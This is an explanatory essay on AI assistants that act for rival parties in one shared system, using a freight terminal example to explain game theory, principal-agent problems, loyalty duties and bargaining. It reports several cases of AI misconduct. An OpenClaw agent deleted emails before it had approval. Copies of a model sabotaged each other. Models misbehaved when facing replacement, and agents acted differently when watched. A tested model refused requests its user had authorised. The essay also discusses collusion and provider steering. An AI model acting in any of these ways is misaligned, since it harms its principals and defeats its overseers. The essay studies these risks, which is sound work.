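# Role-specific AI assistants serving different parties inside one shared operational system

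## Several assistants, several principals, one shared system

A role-specific AI assistant acts for one party with a particular role in a larger operation. A trucking company might use one to book unloading times, and the warehouse at the other end might use another to plan its crews. Each takes instructions only from its own side, but both use the same booking calendar, so when one takes an hour, the other cannot have it. Buyers and sellers in an online marketplace are in the same position, as are drivers on a road network and programmers who merge code into one repository. Economists have long studied such situations among people and firms. Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now does some of the asking, booking and haggling, faster and more cheaply than a clerk could.

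An assistant's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) uses the word in the same sense. A *role* is a position in the system, such as carrier, buyer or dispatcher, with its own goals, permissions and information. The *shared system* is what all the assistants act through. It has a state (which hours are still free), a capacity (how many trucks it can unload) and rules (who may book, how early, and the penalty for cancelling). The *operator* runs the system and sets those rules, often with interests of its own. For example, a terminal owner who earns storage fees has little reason to hurry goods out. The *provider* is the company whose model an assistant runs on. Two rival carriers may well have the same provider, and their assistants are then likely to react alike to the same news.

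Assistants can affect one another without exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, counts any channel through which one agent affects another as a link between them. Reading and writing the same files is enough, and so is sharing a booking calendar. When one carrier's assistant books the seven o'clock hour, the options change for every other assistant.

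### A freight terminal in the morning

In a simple example, a small freight terminal has one dock, which takes one truck in each of four morning slots, at six, seven, eight and nine. Three carriers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, send trucks there, and a truck that misses the morning slots has to wait until the afternoon. A warehouse stands behind the dock. A shipper owns the goods on some of the trucks, and the terminal operator runs the booking calendar. Each of these parties has its own assistant, which can see the free slots and send messages to the other assistants.

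| Principal | What it wants from the morning | What it knows and the others do not |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers (Alder, Birch, Cedar) | Early slots, no unpaid waiting | Where the trucks really are, and what an hour's delay costs |
| Warehouse | An even flow of trucks, no overtime | How many people turned up for the shift |
| Shipper | Its urgent goods first, low charges | Which goods are urgent, and what speed is worth |
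| Terminal operator | A busy dock, fee income, few disputes | Planned repairs, and how the system ranks requests |

The parties share many interests. None of them gains when a truck drives home still full, or when the calendar shows a free slot that doesn't exist. They disagree about who goes first and who pays. Only one truck can have the six o'clock slot, and a waiting truck costs money because it uses up driver's hours and misses its next load. The carrier wants to bill the shipper, the shipper thinks the warehouse was slow, and the warehouse manager remembers that the truck came late. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive situation, and Hammond and colleagues think nearly every real interaction of strategic interest is one.

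### The same morning with one owner

If a single company owned the trucks, the goods, the warehouse and the dock, the assistants could keep their separate roles and most of the conflict would disappear. *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes teams like this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agents have their own credentials and tools, and they split the work of maintaining a codebase into separate jobs for triaging feedback, writing code and reviewing changes. People set one overall goal for the team, and a person settles the hard trade-offs. A reviewing agent may reject what a coding agent wrote, but both work for the same company.

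Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two experiments that give some idea of how much a common goal matters. In the first, researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and the job of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built themselves tools and specialised, and a swarm running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. But in the core code, where the researchers also had agents search alone, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. In the second experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing at the start that the others existed, and they sabotaged one another. The comparison is loose because the tasks also differed, and 15 projects gave the agents room to work separately that a single program did not. The terminal also has limited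 room, so in that respect it is closer to the second experiment.

Another option is for one assistant to serve all the principals. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine this arrangement in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* and observe that developers have mostly built these systems to satisfy one dominant user. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single coordinator with one assistant per user in four simulated settings, and the separate assistants produced the worse group outcome in every one. But for one coordinator to run the terminal's morning, Alder would have to tell it what a delay costs and trust it not to use that knowledge in Birch's favour. Rivals seldom agree to this. The operator could offer to coordinate, but it collects fees and so has its own interest in the outcome.

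### Why two sensible bookings make a bad morning

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which several parties make choices and each party's result depends on what the others choose. A game is specified by its players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices.

Suppose that one morning Cedar has nothing to deliver, and Alder and Birch have two trucks each, just enough to fill the four slots. Each truck unloaded that morning is worth $100 to its carrier, and a spare slot is worth $30 as insurance against a late truck. Each assistant requests either two or three slots. The booking system fills the first request it receives and gives the other carrier what remains. Each request is equally likely to arrive first. The table shows the average payoffs in dollars, with Alder's before Birch's.

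| | Birch asks for two | Birch asks for three |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder asks for two** | 200, 200 | 150, 215 |
| **Alder asks for three** | 215, 150 | 165, 165 |

In the lower left cell, Alder's request lands first half the time. Alder then gets three slots, worth $230, and Birch gets one, worth $100. The other half of the time, Birch gets its two slots and Alder gets the remaining two, worth $200 to each. Alder therefore averages $215 and Birch $150. When both ask for three, the quicker carrier gets $230 and the slower one $100, so each averages $165.

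If Birch asks for two, Alder raises its average from $200 to $215 by asking for three instead of two. If Birch asks for three, Alder raises its average from $150 to $165 by also asking for three. Three is better for Alder either way, and the same is true for Birch. So both ask for three and average $165, when both could have averaged $200 by asking for two. This outcome is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and this game, the prisoner's dilemma, is the best-known in game theory.

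The trouble arises because neither assistant counts the costs it puts on the other party. By asking for a third slot, Alder gains $15 and costs Birch $50. The $50 is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that one party's action has for others and that the party leaves out of its own calculations. A more obedient assistant would not help, because one that perfectly served only Alder would still ask for three slots. Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. In their example, an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, and its user could choose one later and cancel the rest. A person could do the same by phone, but few would take the time.

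Charging more than $30 for a spare slot would solve the problem in this table, but the operator may not know that figure. It is *private information*, which means that one party knows it, it affects the outcome, and the others cannot observe it. If one of Alder's trucks carries fresh fish and the spare slot is really worth $120, the terminal as a whole does better when Alder has three slots, because Alder gains $120 and Birch loses $100. But the operator cannot tell whether the load is really urgent, because any assistant can write "urgent" on any load.

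The table also covers only one morning, and the same carriers will meet again tomorrow. Hammond and colleagues note that when agents can react to each other's earlier choices, trust and retaliation can affect what they do. Alder might settle for two slots today because Birch would otherwise take three for the rest of the week. But it would be unwise to count on this restraint. When Anthropic's researchers had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them exchange messages, the agents all settled on the same strategy and turned on each other at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

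### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among agents by whether the agents have the same goals and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but their actions conflict. For example, two trucks meet at a terminal gate, neither driver minds who goes first, and both pull forward. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to pull right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to pull left, following the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in two. Because the researchers built in the conflict, the result is weak evidence of how often such failures happen on real roads. But it shows that two assistants can block an emergency vehicle even when each follows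 a good rule.

They use *conflict* to mean any outcome in a mixed-motive situation that lies off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one party could do better without making another worse off. The $165 cell is a conflict by this definition, even without an open dispute. The lopsided cells don't count, because no other cell helps one carrier without hurting the other. With $215 for Alder and $150 for Birch, however, the two carriers together have $35 less than they could. If they could pay each other, this outcome would count as a conflict, because Birch could give Alder $20 to ask for only two slots, leaving Alder with $220 and Birch with $180.

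*Collusion* is cooperation that ought not to happen, usually secret and harmful to a third party. The assistants of Alder and Birch collude if they agree on the rate they will quote the shipper. The collusion is explicit if they exchange messages about the rate, and tacit if they arrive at the same high rate without doing so. To the two rivals, an agreement to quote one price looks much like an agreement to take two slots each, since both leave them better off, but only the price agreement harms the shipper, who pays more.

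Hammond and colleagues think that general progress in reasoning and communication will tend to reduce miscoordination. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' own objectives work against the desired outcome and more capable agents may make things worse. When they published their survey in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *New Report*, described most of these dynamics as yet to emerge. By August 2026, Anthropic's researchers were basing their test with three rival rewrites on behaviour they had seen in real deployment.

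### How much governance the parties share

The options for dealing with a failure depend on who has authority over the assistants involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, based on the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent and can change or stop any of them, as in the terminal with one owner. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy their own agents into a shared environment and accept a common set of rules, which they may negotiate themselves or take from a mediating party. Alder cannot inspect Birch's assistant, but both companies have signed the terminal's booking terms, and the operator can enforce those terms against either. *Open environments* have no central authority. If an unknown freight broker's assistant sends Alder's assistant an unsolicited offer of a load,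 Alder can rely only on what it can verify itself. An organisation moves between these levels by choosing where to deploy its agents, which need not become more capable.

Assistants for different parties in one operational system belong mostly at the federated level, because the system has an operator and rules, and no party controls the others' assistants. The fit is imperfect, since Reid and colleagues treat divergent incentives as a risk that first appears at the federated level, and people inside one organisation can have divergent incentives too. Two research groups that share a computing budget answer to the same management, but each would still like its own jobs to run first. Their employer could overrule either assistant once someone noticed the conflict, whereas Alder's rivals could not overrule Alder's assistant.

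### Where assistants already meet

The simplest case in 2026 is a group dinner order. Paliskara and colleagues, citing code published by the delivery company DoorDash, report that several people's agents can add dishes to one group cart. The cart is a small shared system with one bill and one checkout.

Shared work channels are a more mixed case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) presents an assistant that joins a company's Slack, a workplace chat program. Each channel has one Claude and anyone in the channel can give it work, so one assistant has many principals. Across channels, however, administrators set up what amount to separate identities, each with its own tools and memory, and the one for sales does not share its memory with the one for engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes similar shared agents, which teams build and use in ChatGPT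 or Slack within permissions that the organisation sets. A firm can easily end up with several such assistants working on the same documents, each taking instructions from a different team.

Supplier negotiation most resembles the terminal, because the parties are separate firms with money at stake. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, the shipping group Maersk and the telephone company Vodafone run AI negotiators that close more binding deals with suppliers than any human team could handle. This account comes from a trade outlet, not the companies themselves, and an AI buyer may still face a human seller.

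When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Agents that served different people in the same organisation could still encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. Companies gave their public-facing agents narrow tasks and strict guardrails. Consumers have been less careful. Some now run broad-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw, which pursue open-ended requests with a good deal of freedom, and these assistants have begun to use companies' customer services without approval from any risk department.

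## How an assistant comes to stand for its role, and where it falls short

In the terminal example, Alder's assistant pursued exactly what Alder wanted. Real assistants have much less information about what their party wants. Alder's dispatcher knows that one driver refuses night shifts, and that the fish buyer complains about every late load while the timber yard never does. Most of this knowledge never reaches the assistant. The dispatcher types a few sentences, and a software vendor combines them with its own standard text into a *prompt*, the written instructions that a language model receives before it starts work. The model then responds in the way its training makes likely. Information can be lost at each step.

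Alder bears the consequences of the assistant's bookings. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) applies to AI agents Thomas Hobbes's rule that an actor who makes a covenant by authority "bindeth thereby the author". On this view, when the assistant books a slot within its authority, Alder has booked it.

### From a wish to a booking

People leave things out partly because explaining them takes work. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe users of AI agents in markets as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort they save. A dispatcher who had to write three pages before the assistant could book one slot would phone the terminal instead. People may also give instructions that have little to do with the outcome they want. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an office market in which Claude agents traded for employees, one participant asked for an agent that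 would haggle like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck".

Some people lose more at this step than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that practised users argue with the AI and refine its work, while unpractised users seldom do and can expect less success with all but the simplest tasks.

Imas and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Agentic Interactions*, where they matched agents written by different people against various counterparties. The results depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The writer's gender and personality helped predict an agent's results, even though the agent had no access to either, and the effect was sometimes the reverse of the one seen when people deal face to face. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency". Two carriers could therefore buy the same software and get different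 results because one dispatcher writes better instructions.

An assistant can fail to follow even a clear instruction. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites a security researcher at Meta who told an OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted them without waiting. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small office shop, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. One likely reason is that developers train models to help whoever is talking to them, and in a shop that person is the customer. Alder's assistant is in the same position whenever the warehouse's assistant sends it a message.

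### A market for books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an assistant learns about the person it represents. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent a Claude-powered agent onto an open trading floor to pitch books and negotiate trades with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to get a summer read they would enjoy.

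The participants also ranked ten books by interest, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with their agent's. On average, the agent put 61% of the possible pairs of books in the same order as its person did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is, but the agent still got nearly two in five pairs wrong.

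The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they did not know enough about their participants' preferences. Suppose an agent swaps its book for one it ranks higher. If its mistakes are spread evenly across all pairs of books, roughly 39% of such swaps leave the person with a book they like less. Better haggling cannot fix this, because it only makes the agent more likely to get the book it wrongly ranks higher. The harm is probably smaller than this suggests, since an agent is most likely to confuse books that its person likes about equally.

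The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This does not necessarily contradict Imas and colleagues. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, points out that they used one model throughout and changed only the people writing the prompts, so differences between models could not show up. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) concluded that prompt strategy was a central cause of the results in their competition, which had 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations. *Project Swap* made a more direct comparison by varying both models and instructions on the same trading floors. However, its researchers wrote the alternative instructions themselves, and 286 people competing to win may have found wordings that mattered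 more.

A longer interview or access to a person's records might let an agent learn that the person has already read the book, but a stronger model or a cleverer prompt would not. Several providers now sell assistants with this kind of access. *Anthropic dévoile Claude Duet, un agent IA qui travaille pour vous* (Lellouche, 2026) describes one that watches the user's apps, sends a summary every morning and carries out tasks in the background, and presents it as a rival to Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Such an assistant should learn more than anyone could say in five minutes, but it also lets the provider see much more of the person's life.

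### Hidden information and hidden action

In *Project Swap*, the principal knew things that the agent did not, whereas economists usually worry about the reverse. In a *principal-agent problem*, one party delegates a task to another that knows more about the work and may have different goals. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes two forms of the problem. *Hidden information*, or adverse selection, concerns what the agent is like before the principal takes it on. Alder may be unable to tell from a vendor's sales video whether its assistant bargains well. *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does afterwards. If the assistant reports that nine o'clock was the best slot available, Alder does not know whether it checked the other three. The *agency loss* is the gap between the result the principal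 intended and the one it gets.

The usual remedy with people is to pay for results. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing by working hard, so the miner doesn't, and the owner expects $1,000 before wages. If the owner instead pays a $100 bonus for a large find and nothing otherwise, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by about $33. If the miner would accept less than that for the extra effort, the miner works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

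A bonus of this kind doesn't motivate a language model, which has no use for money. A model also doesn't get tired, so it lacks the miner's reason for slacking. An assistant's goals can still differ from its principal's because of how the provider trained it or what the prompt left out. Rauba and colleagues also point to simulated tests in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement. For an assistant that books unloading slots, a bad default or a missing instruction is probably a more common problem.

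Hidden action also takes a different form, because an assistant can keep a complete log, which few clerks do, but a log does not explain everything. Rauba and colleagues note that a model's behaviour is hard to work out from the numbers inside it, and that the reasons it gives for a decision may be ones it composed afterwards. In a system with several agents, each agent also reads material that its supervisor never sees.

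A principal can test software far more thoroughly than it could test an employee. Alder could put five assistants through the same hundred simulated mornings before choosing one, much as Anthropic re-ran its trading floors. But an assistant may behave differently in real use. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates, so the sessions Alder watches may be a poor guide to those it doesn't watch.

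Alder could also delegate less. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an adviser, which makes proposals for a person to accept or reject; a coach, which criticises the person's own proposals; and a delegate, which acts while the person watches. An adviser or a coach leaves less room for hidden action but takes up the time that the assistant was supposed to save. If the good slots go within seconds, only a delegate is fast enough. Watching a delegate also has limits. Baronchelli observes that participants in *Project Deal* saw the deals they got but had no way to see the ones they might have got.

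### Giving an assistant the wrong goal on purpose

A gap between the principal's goals and the assistant's is not always a defect, because a principal can profit by creating one deliberately, a practice called *strategic delegation*. The economist John Vickers showed this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), as did Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987).

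Suppose Alder and Birch are the only carriers on a route. Each week their assistants simultaneously decide how many loads to carry. Every load costs $10 to carry, and the price of a load in dollars is 100 minus the total number of loads. If Alder carries *a* loads and Birch carries *b*, Alder's profit is *a* × (90 − *a* − *b*). For any given *b*, this is largest when *a* = (90 − *b*)/2. Birch's best choice is likewise *b* = (90 − *a*)/2. Both conditions hold only when each carries 30 loads. The price is then $40, and each carrier makes a profit of 30 × ($40 − $10) = $900.

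Now Alder instructs its assistant to count an imaginary $22.50 for every load it carries, on top of the real profit, and makes sure that Birch knows. The assistant's best choice becomes *a* = (112.5 − *b*)/2, which is higher than before for every *b*. Birch's assistant still pursues only real profit, so it cuts back in anticipation of Alder's increase. Alder now carries 45 loads and Birch carries 22.5 (an average over several weeks), and the price falls to $32.50. Alder earns $1,012.50 in real profit and Birch earns $506.25. Alder's owner cares only about profit, but earns more of it when the assistant values volume as well.

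Birch can give its assistant the same kind of instruction. If each carrier picks the best imaginary bonus for itself, given the other's, both choose $18.

| Instructions to the assistants | Loads carried (Alder, Birch) | Price | Weekly profit (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pursue profit | 30, 30 | $40 | $900, $900 |
| Only Alder's is aggressive | 45, 22.5 | $32.50 | $1,012.50, $506.25 |
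| Both are aggressive | 36, 36 | $28 | $648, $648 |

The carriers are in another prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if both dropped the bonus, but a carrier that dropped it alone would earn only $576. The shippers benefit because they now send 72 loads at $28 instead of 60 at $40. The difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay grows by $792 a week, while the two carriers together lose $504.

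The instruction helps Alder only if Birch knows about it and believes that Alder will stick to it. If Alder keeps the $22.50 bonus secret, Birch's assistant still carries 30 loads, Alder's carries 41.25, and Alder earns about $773, less than if it had left its assistant alone. Fershtman and Judd were thinking of managers' pay contracts, which rivals may learn about and which take some effort to change. A prompt is a weaker commitment, because rivals cannot read it and Alder can rewrite it in a minute. The choice of model might be a stronger commitment than a prompt. If models differ as much as *Project Swap* suggests, a carrier that is publicly tied to a tough model may not need to disclose its instructions.

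Providers may not allow this, however. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic, before sending its own agents into such bargaining, is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. In this example, restraint would suit the carriers best. If one provider supplied both assistants and refused to let either become aggressive, each carrier would keep its $900 and the shippers would go on paying $40. Whether owners gain from aggression or restraint also depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd found that when rivals set prices rather than quantities, owners gain by making their managers less aggressive, and customers then pay more.

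### Whose side the assistant is on

Alder chose the gap in that example, but its provider could also create one without telling Alder. Genasci Smith and colleagues give Amazon as their main example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced an agent called "Buy for Me", which buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made this part of "Alexa for Shopping", which uses a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data to recommend products and buy them. This gives the shopper more choice. It also gives Amazon a record of every purchase, including those from competitors, and Amazon has a reason to favour its advertising partners. Users do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. The brief gives no evidence that the agent steers anyone, so the example shows only a motive and an opportunity to do so.

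Amazon both provides the assistant and operates a marketplace. A terminal operator could be in the same position if it offered carriers a free booking assistant. If the operator earns storage fees whenever goods wait, an assistant with a slight bias towards late slots would increase its revenue, and no single carrier would be likely to notice.

The contracts do little to rule this out. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four used accuracy warnings, liability caps and similar clauses to put most of the risk of relying on the product onto the user. None accepted a duty of loyalty. OpenAI's agreement for business customers goes further and states that the two sides are independent contractors, not agents.

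### The case for a legal duty of loyalty

Fiduciaries, such as lawyers, trustees and many financial advisers, are legally required to put someone else's interests before their own. Genasci Smith and colleagues want US law to treat the companies behind consumer AI agents as fiduciaries, starting with healthcare and finance. The duty would fall on the company that trained the model and the company that offers it to users, since the software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment.

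They propose four obligations. Companies would have to disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent. They could not steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. And the agent would have to get the user's agreement before taking certain high-stakes actions.

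The brief argues that disclosure alone, though simpler, is too weak because the user often never sees the options that the agent passed over. It also argues that judges are unlikely to create the duty from existing law, which treats software as a tool of the person using it and requires the principal in an agency relationship to have direct control over what the agent does. So Congress would have to act. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and forbid agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August.

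Lina Khan and David Pozen raised an older objection to this kind of duty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of a social media company owe duties to shareholders, and could hardly put users first while the business depended on selling users' attention. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance companies already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. This reply is fair for a hospital, whose patients pay for its care, but less convincing for a shopping assistant that is free because sellers pay for placement.

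Companies also fear open-ended liability, which Greenwood considers a legitimate worry. The brief tries to address it by limiting the duty to the task the user has delegated. Greenwood wants companies to accept specific duties by contract, such as never letting a seller's commission influence a recommendation without disclosing it. Software for law firms offers a precedent. A lawyer's communications with a client can lose their legal protection if an outsider sees them, but since *United States v. Kovel* (1961) that protection has extended to outsiders who act as the lawyer's agent and are needed for the legal advice. Many suppliers to law firms accept a limited agency role because their customers could not safely use the product otherwise. It is much less clear whether ordinary shoppers would pay extra for the same promise.

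Proving that an assistant steered its user is a harder problem. If a travel assistant books an expensive hotel that belongs to the provider's partner, it may have steered the user or misjudged what the user likes. After a short chat, the agents in *Project Swap* got 39% of pairs wrong with no commission involved, so a few bad choices prove very little. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users cannot see steering and that each user usually loses little, which is why they do not want to rely on private lawsuits alone. Unlike a single user, a regulator with access to thousands of bookings could check whether the errors favour the provider's partners more often than chance would explain.

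The duty would also leave the conflicts at the terminal largely unchanged, since a loyal assistant would still ask for the third slot. The proposal covers only consumers, so it would not apply to Alder, which is a company. If it did cover companies, and Alder and Birch used the same provider, that provider would owe loyalty to both sides of every dispute between them. Law firms usually turn down such work, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users can hardly avoid it.

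### Testing for loyalty

Greenwood has turned the contractual approach into a test. The agent receives a contract listing its duties and a file setting out what the user has authorised, such as spending limits, approved sellers and preferences. It works through 47 scenarios, in which the principal is a consumer in 40 and a business in seven. Seven fixed checks cover questions with definite answers, such as whether the agent offered the user a chance to confirm. A language model then judges whether the whole response was what a loyal agent would have done.

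In April 2026 Greenwood ran the test on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old. The model passed the confirmation check in all 47 scenarios. The final judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer responses and all seven business ones. In the most interesting failures, the model was too cautious and refused requests the user had authorised, citing concerns about permission that nothing in the scenario called for. A carrier would lose its slot if its assistant waited for approval it had already been given.

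The results are weaker evidence about conflicts of interest than the totals suggest. Only three of the 47 scenarios tested whether a seller's payment would sway the agent. It passed all three, but an agent that gave in half the time would also pass all three in one run out of eight. Greenwood acknowledges the small numbers, and adds that the scenarios are hand-picked and that nobody has yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs.

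The test measures whether a model follows a contract it is given, and was not designed to detect disloyalty from other sources. A provider could favour its partners' hotels through training, or through the search results it feeds to the assistant, without changing the contract. The assistant could then follow every instruction it received and still recommend the wrong hotel for its user.

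## Bargaining when each side hides something

Even a loyal assistant that knows exactly what its principal wants can miss a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose the terminal lets carriers resell their slots, and Birch holds the six o'clock slot. The slot is worth $50 to Alder, and giving it up would cost Birch $20, so any price in between leaves both better off. Economists call the $30 difference the *surplus*, or the gains from trade. But each assistant knows only its own carrier's figure.

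Birch's assistant has to name a price. As far as it can tell, the slot is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to Alder. At a price of *p* dollars, Alder buys with probability (100 − *p*)/100, and Birch gains *p* − 20 if the sale goes through. The expected gain, (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*)/100, peaks at $16 when the price is $60. At $21, almost every worthwhile sale would go through, but Birch would make only a dollar on each. So Birch's assistant asks for $60, Alder's assistant refuses, and the $30 is lost, even though neither assistant made a mistake.

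Talking doesn't help much, because Alder's assistant has a reason to claim the slot is worth little whatever the truth is. If it admitted the slot was worth $50 to Alder, Birch's assistant would ask for $49. Birch's assistant knows this and ignores the claim. Birch's assistant could cut its price after a refusal, but if Alder's assistant expects a cut, it may refuse $60 even when the slot is worth $90.

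### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can eliminate this problem. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single item. Each knows its own valuation and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of its own. Any value within a party's range can occur, and the two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Both parties care only about their expected gain in money.

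Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item always goes to whoever values it more, neither party expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts in money. This applies to every procedure, from sealed bids to a month of chat between assistants.

Getting both sides to report honestly requires a subsidy. Alder will state its true value if it is charged Birch's cost, because nothing Alder says can then change the price it pays. Likewise, Birch will state its true cost if it receives Alder's value. But if the slot is worth $60 to Alder and $40 to Birch, Alder pays $40, Birch receives $60, and someone else has to provide the other $20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other scheme eliminates the shortfall. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the subsidy has to average at least $16.67 per meeting, which equals the entire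 expected gain from trade.

The theorem would not apply if everyone knew that the slot was worth at least $60 to Alder and cost Birch at most $40, because a fixed price of $50 would always work. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove its valuation. If Alder's assistant could show Birch's assistant a contract stating the penalty for a late delivery, Birch would no longer have to guess what the slot is worth to Alder.

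### What the best procedure achieves

The theorem rules out a perfect result but leaves open how much the parties lose. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out a simple case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each submit a sealed price. They trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and otherwise they don't trade.

Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, so deals with a smaller gain don't happen.

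Neither side gains by being more generous. Let 1 stand for $100, and suppose the slot is worth $60 to Alder. Alder bids $48.33, while Birch's ask could be anywhere from $25 to $91.67. Raising the bid by a dollar adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a deal that would earn Alder $11.67, an average gain of about 17.5 cents. It also adds 50 cents to the price in the 35% of cases where the lower bid would have succeeded anyway, an average loss of about 17.5 cents. These effects cancel, so Alder has no reason to bid higher or lower. If Birch's cost is $40, Birch asks for $51.67, which is more than Alder's bid, and the two carriers miss a deal worth $20 to them together.

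A gain of size *d* has probability density 1 − *d*, so the largest possible average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Starting the integral at 1/4 instead gives 9/64. The parties therefore realise 9/64 ÷ 1/6, or about 84%, of the possible gains. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure can do better in this case. The same auction has other equilibria, and some are much worse.

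### Why patience is power

Bargainers who take turns making offers also have to consider what they lose by waiting. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), Ariel Rubinstein modeled two parties who alternate offers on how to divide a surplus of known size until one accepts. A dollar received one round later is worth δ₁ dollars now to the first party and δ₂ dollars now to the second. These *discount factors* lie between 0 and 1, and a higher one means more patience.

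Let *x*₁ be the share that the first party keeps when it makes the offer, and *x*₂ the share that the second party keeps when it does. The first party has to offer only as much as the second could get by refusing and making its own offer a round later, which is δ₂*x*₂ in today's money. So *x*₁ = 1 − δ₂*x*₂, and by the same reasoning *x*₂ = 1 − δ₁*x*₁. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

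*x*₁ = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose Alder and Birch are dividing $100, Alder makes the first offer, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Alder gets $52.63. If Birch's discount factor drops to 0.4 because its truck is carrying fish, Alder gets $93.75. Birch accepts the remaining $6.25 because holding out would get it $15.63 a round later, which is worth $6.25 to it now.

The parties in Rubinstein's bargaining model agree at once because each can work out what the other will accept. Private information causes delay. A buyer with more to gain loses more by waiting, so a refusal is some evidence that the deal is worth little to the buyer. A buyer with much to gain may therefore also refuse, to appear to have little to gain.

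### Language models and a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, by Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu, puts language models into a game with hidden information and costly delay. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60 a unit. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two levels are equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Some deal is always worth making, but private information affects the size of the order, the time it takes to agree and the division of the surplus.

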